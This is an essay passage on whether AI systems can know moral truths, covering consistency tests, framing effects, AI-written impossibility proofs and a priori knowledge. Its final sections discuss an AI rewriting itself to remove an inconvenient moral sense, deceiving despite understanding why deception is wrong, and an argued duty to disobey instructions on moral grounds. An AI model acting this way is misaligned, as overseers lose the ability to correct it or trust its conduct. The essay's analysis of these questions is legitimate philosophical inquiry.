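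They think researchers should mostly stop looking for correct answers, since reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. Researchers should instead ask whether a system is reasonable, as we do with other people. On their account, a reasonable system gives verdicts within an acceptable range and good reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes.

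These would be better tests of whether we can live and work with an AI system, which is what Snoswell and colleagues mainly care about. They wouldn't show whether it knows moral truths, because people still have to decide which verdicts are acceptable. In a society where most people accepted slavery, a panel of judges might have called a defence of slavery reasonable and failed a system that demanded immediate abolition.

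### Order and framing effects in language models

It is easier to test whether a model treats similar cases alike, because researchers don't need to know which verdict is right. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short scenarios and asked which act was morally worse. The acts involved seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. If a model rates one act worse than a second, and the second worse than a third, it should also rate the first worse than the third. Otherwise its choices don't fit any ranking of how bad the acts are.

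Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, covering six levels of severity in two orders of presentation. The researchers measured the probability that the model would choose each act in a pair. When they counted the more probable act as the model's choice, the choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. The number fell to eight when they required a probability of at least 90% for each choice.

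Reversing the order of the two acts in each pair changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons, giving a different ranking or a different set of inconsistencies. In one case, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same results in both orders for three of its six comparisons.

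The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and measured only the first word of each answer, so the models might do better if they could reason first. However, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, report that explicit reasoning made verdicts only slightly more stable. They tested four models that are now fairly old on 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Small edits to a story, such as altering the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the rate at which some of the models changed their verdicts when asked the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

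Some of these changes may be reasonable, since people often leave out awkward facts when they tell their own story. Changes caused by how the researchers asked for a verdict are harder to defend. When they asked in three different ways, a model gave the same verdict all three times in only 35.7% of cases. That figure probably exaggerates the inconsistency a little, because one of the three ways let the model answer freely, and human readers often disagreed about which verdict a free answer expressed.

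Emotions also seem to affect models' moral judgments. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes tests in which induced emotions reversed up to 20% of seven models' yes-or-no judgments. Positive emotions made the models more approving, and negative ones made them less approving.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' judgments also depend on order and framing, so these results don't show that models are worse than people. More capable models were less affected by emotion, and later ones may be very consistent. That would remove one reason to distrust their moral judgments, but the judgments could still be wrong.

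### Claude's three impossibility proofs

Within moral philosophy, AI systems might be expected to do best at proofs. A writer on charity and population ethics tested this by asking Claude for new impossibility proofs in three sessions, with different guidance each time. He gave the results only a quick check.

| What Claude set out to prove | His verdict |
|---|---|
| Being uncertain between moral theories does not avoid Arrhenius's impossibility result | Somewhat interesting, but intuitively obvious |
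| A view that values both total welfare and reducing people's worst complaints either violates transitivity or reduces to a single scale | Uninteresting, because the definition of reducing complaints does all the work |
| No AI agent can satisfy five reasonable conditions for being aligned with human values | Uninteresting, because it is a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970 |

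Sen's theorem is, roughly, that no rule for making social choices can always respect unanimous preferences and also give people the final say over some private matters. If no society can do both, an AI agent can't either. Claude pointed out the weaknesses of the second and third proofs without being asked.

A reader of the proofs was less impressed, noting that the first one introduces an axiom it never uses. Claude wrote that the axiom plays almost no role, then that it matters, and then that the result holds without it. Another proof includes "e.g." in the formal statement of an axiom. The reader had found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, even the parts that resemble mathematics. He suggested that this is because their training text contains little bad mathematics but a huge amount of bad philosophy.

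Three sessions are weak evidence of what AI systems can do, especially since the reader suspected that Claude hadn't used its extended reasoning. But the faults are instructive because software could catch some of them. A proof assistant would reject a vague axiom, and a theorem prover can find unused premises, as Oppenheimer and Zalta's did with Anselm's argument. Judging whether a valid theorem is trivial is much harder to automate.

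### What agreement between models would show

If many AI systems gave the same answer to a hard moral question, their agreement would be stronger evidence that the answer was true the more independent the systems were of one another.

Suppose a moral question has a correct yes-or-no answer, we initially think yes and no equally likely, and each of ten models has a 70% chance of getting it right. If one model says yes, the odds that yes is correct are 7 to 3. If all ten say yes and their errors are independent, the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 5,000 to 1. But if all ten learned the answer from the same source and repeat it, the odds are still 7 to 3.

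Real models are somewhere in between. Developers train them on much of the same text and with similar kinds of human feedback, so they are likely to share many errors. Shared errors are less of a problem with proofs, because even if two models make the same mistake, Lean can reject both proofs.

Apparent agreement can also come from the way researchers combine answers. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across all 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have nearly the same moral ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Yet none of these average rankings matched the choices in any single set. A made-up example with three acts, A, B and C, shows how this can happen:

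| Order of presentation | Chance of judging A worse than B | Chance of judging B worse than C | Chance of judging A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reversed | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the original order, the model tends to judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the reversed order, this cycle runs the other way. The averages give a ranking in which A is worst and C is least bad, but the model's judgments don't follow that ranking in either order.

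A better test of convergence would use systems that learned from different sources. Researchers could train models on texts from traditions that had little contact with one another, and see whether the models agree on questions where the texts disagree. They could also train a model only on writing from societies that accepted slavery, and see whether it came to condemn slavery after considering the arguments. That would be impressive, though the researchers would be judging the result by their own belief that slavery is wrong. They can reasonably rely on that belief, but the same method wouldn't help with moral questions that are still open.

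Even if independent models converged on the same moral views, there would be more than one possible explanation. All human texts come from people with a common evolutionary history, so the models might be learning facts about human nature rather than moral truths. If researchers used simulated agents instead of human texts, the agents might agree only because certain norms help them cooperate.

A more practical test is to change the details of a case and see whether a system responds to the right ones. In Dancy's example of the borrowed book, the system should reconsider its verdict if it learns that the lender stole the book, but not if it reads the same facts in a different order. People can often agree about which details are relevant even when they disagree about the verdict. Failing the test would be a good reason not to trust a system, though passing wouldn't prove that it knows moral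 truths.

### Knowing something because an AI reported it

If an AI system correctly reported that average utilitarianism is false, would we then know that it is false? *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey 2024) discusses a similar question about mathematics.

Duede and Davey's main example is the four colour theorem, which implies that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by having a computer check 1,834 cases, too many for a person to verify by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that we know the theorem only empirically, because we have to trust that the computer is reliable. Duede and Davey side with Tyler Burge, who compared using the computer to relying on memory. A mathematician who remembers proving something can use it without first testing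 her memory. On this view, Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, and so knew the theorem a priori, because they understood exactly how the program worked and it followed the reasoning they would have used.

Language models are different because nobody understands in detail how they reach their answers. Duede and Davey compare this to a mathematical genius whose explanations we can't follow. If she has always been right before, we have good reason to believe her, but only the kind of reason we have to trust a thermometer. They think we can do better if the model writes a formal proof and we run a proof checker we understand. We can then know the theorem a priori, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read and we don't know how the model found it.

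In ethics, proof checking works only for conditional claims. If an AI produced a new impossibility theorem about population ethics and a proof checker verified it, we could know a priori that the theorem's principles conflict. We could not learn which principle is false in the same way, because no proof checker can test that.

We might still trust the AI because of its record, as we trust the genius. But we check her record against theorems that other people have proved, and we would have to check the AI's against moral questions whose answers we already know, such as whether it is wrong to burn babies for fun. Even if it answered all of those correctly, we would learn little about whether it is right about average utilitarianism, which agrees with total utilitarianism whenever the population size stays the same.

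Some philosophers also think there is something wrong with adopting a moral belief just because someone else reports it, even someone reliable. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) applies a similar worry to AI. If we let AI systems make moral decisions for us, our own moral abilities may deteriorate. An assistant that only helps us follow the principles we already hold doesn't improve us either, since those principles may be bad. On this account, we improve only when the assistant shows us correct and convincing moral reasoning.

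This ideal is attractive, but people may not use the reasoning they are given. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants received advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgments whether or not it came with an argument, and whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor. Showing people an argument therefore doesn't ensure that they will judge it for themselves. The quality of the argument also matters, because a system with great skill in philosophy might be just as good at persuading us of something false.

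Arguments still have one advantage over bare verdicts, which is that we can assess them ourselves. If a system argues that average utilitarianism is false because it can favour adding one unhappy person over adding many happy ones, we can check the arithmetic and then consider whether the result is unacceptable. Anyone convinced by the argument has her own reason to accept the conclusion and no longer has to rely on the AI's record.

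### Whether a system would act on what it knew

A system that knew the moral truth might not follow it. A language model, for example, can explain why deception is wrong and still deceive someone. People also break moral rules that they accept, though nobody can break a physical law, and Sekatskaya points out that recognising an obligation is different from being forced to meet it. Snoswell and colleagues think that language models' understanding of moral concepts already far exceeds their moral behaviour.

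Snoswell and colleagues see this gap partly as an opportunity. Recognising good moral reasoning is usually easier than producing it, so developers could use a model's understanding to judge its own or other models' answers, and train those models to behave better. But this would bring back the problem of optimising a stand-in for what we care about, and the judging model might share the faults of the model it judges.

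The effects of training also might not last. Sekatskaya notes that people can't quickly rewire their own brains, whereas an AI system that controlled the computers it runs on could rewrite itself. If its moral sense became inconvenient, the system might remove it. Whether knowing the moral truth would stop it depends partly on whether reason alone can move anyone to act, which Hume denied. If he was right, a system could know every moral truth without being motivated to act on any of them.

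A system that does care also poses a risk. Sekatskaya argues that a moral agent who discovers that her instructions conflict with the moral truth has a duty to disobey them. If an AI system disobeyed for this reason and was right, stopping it might be a serious mistake. But a system that had accepted a false moral theory would behave the same way and could argue just as confidently. The people in charge would have to decide whether to stop it without being able to check which kind of system they had.
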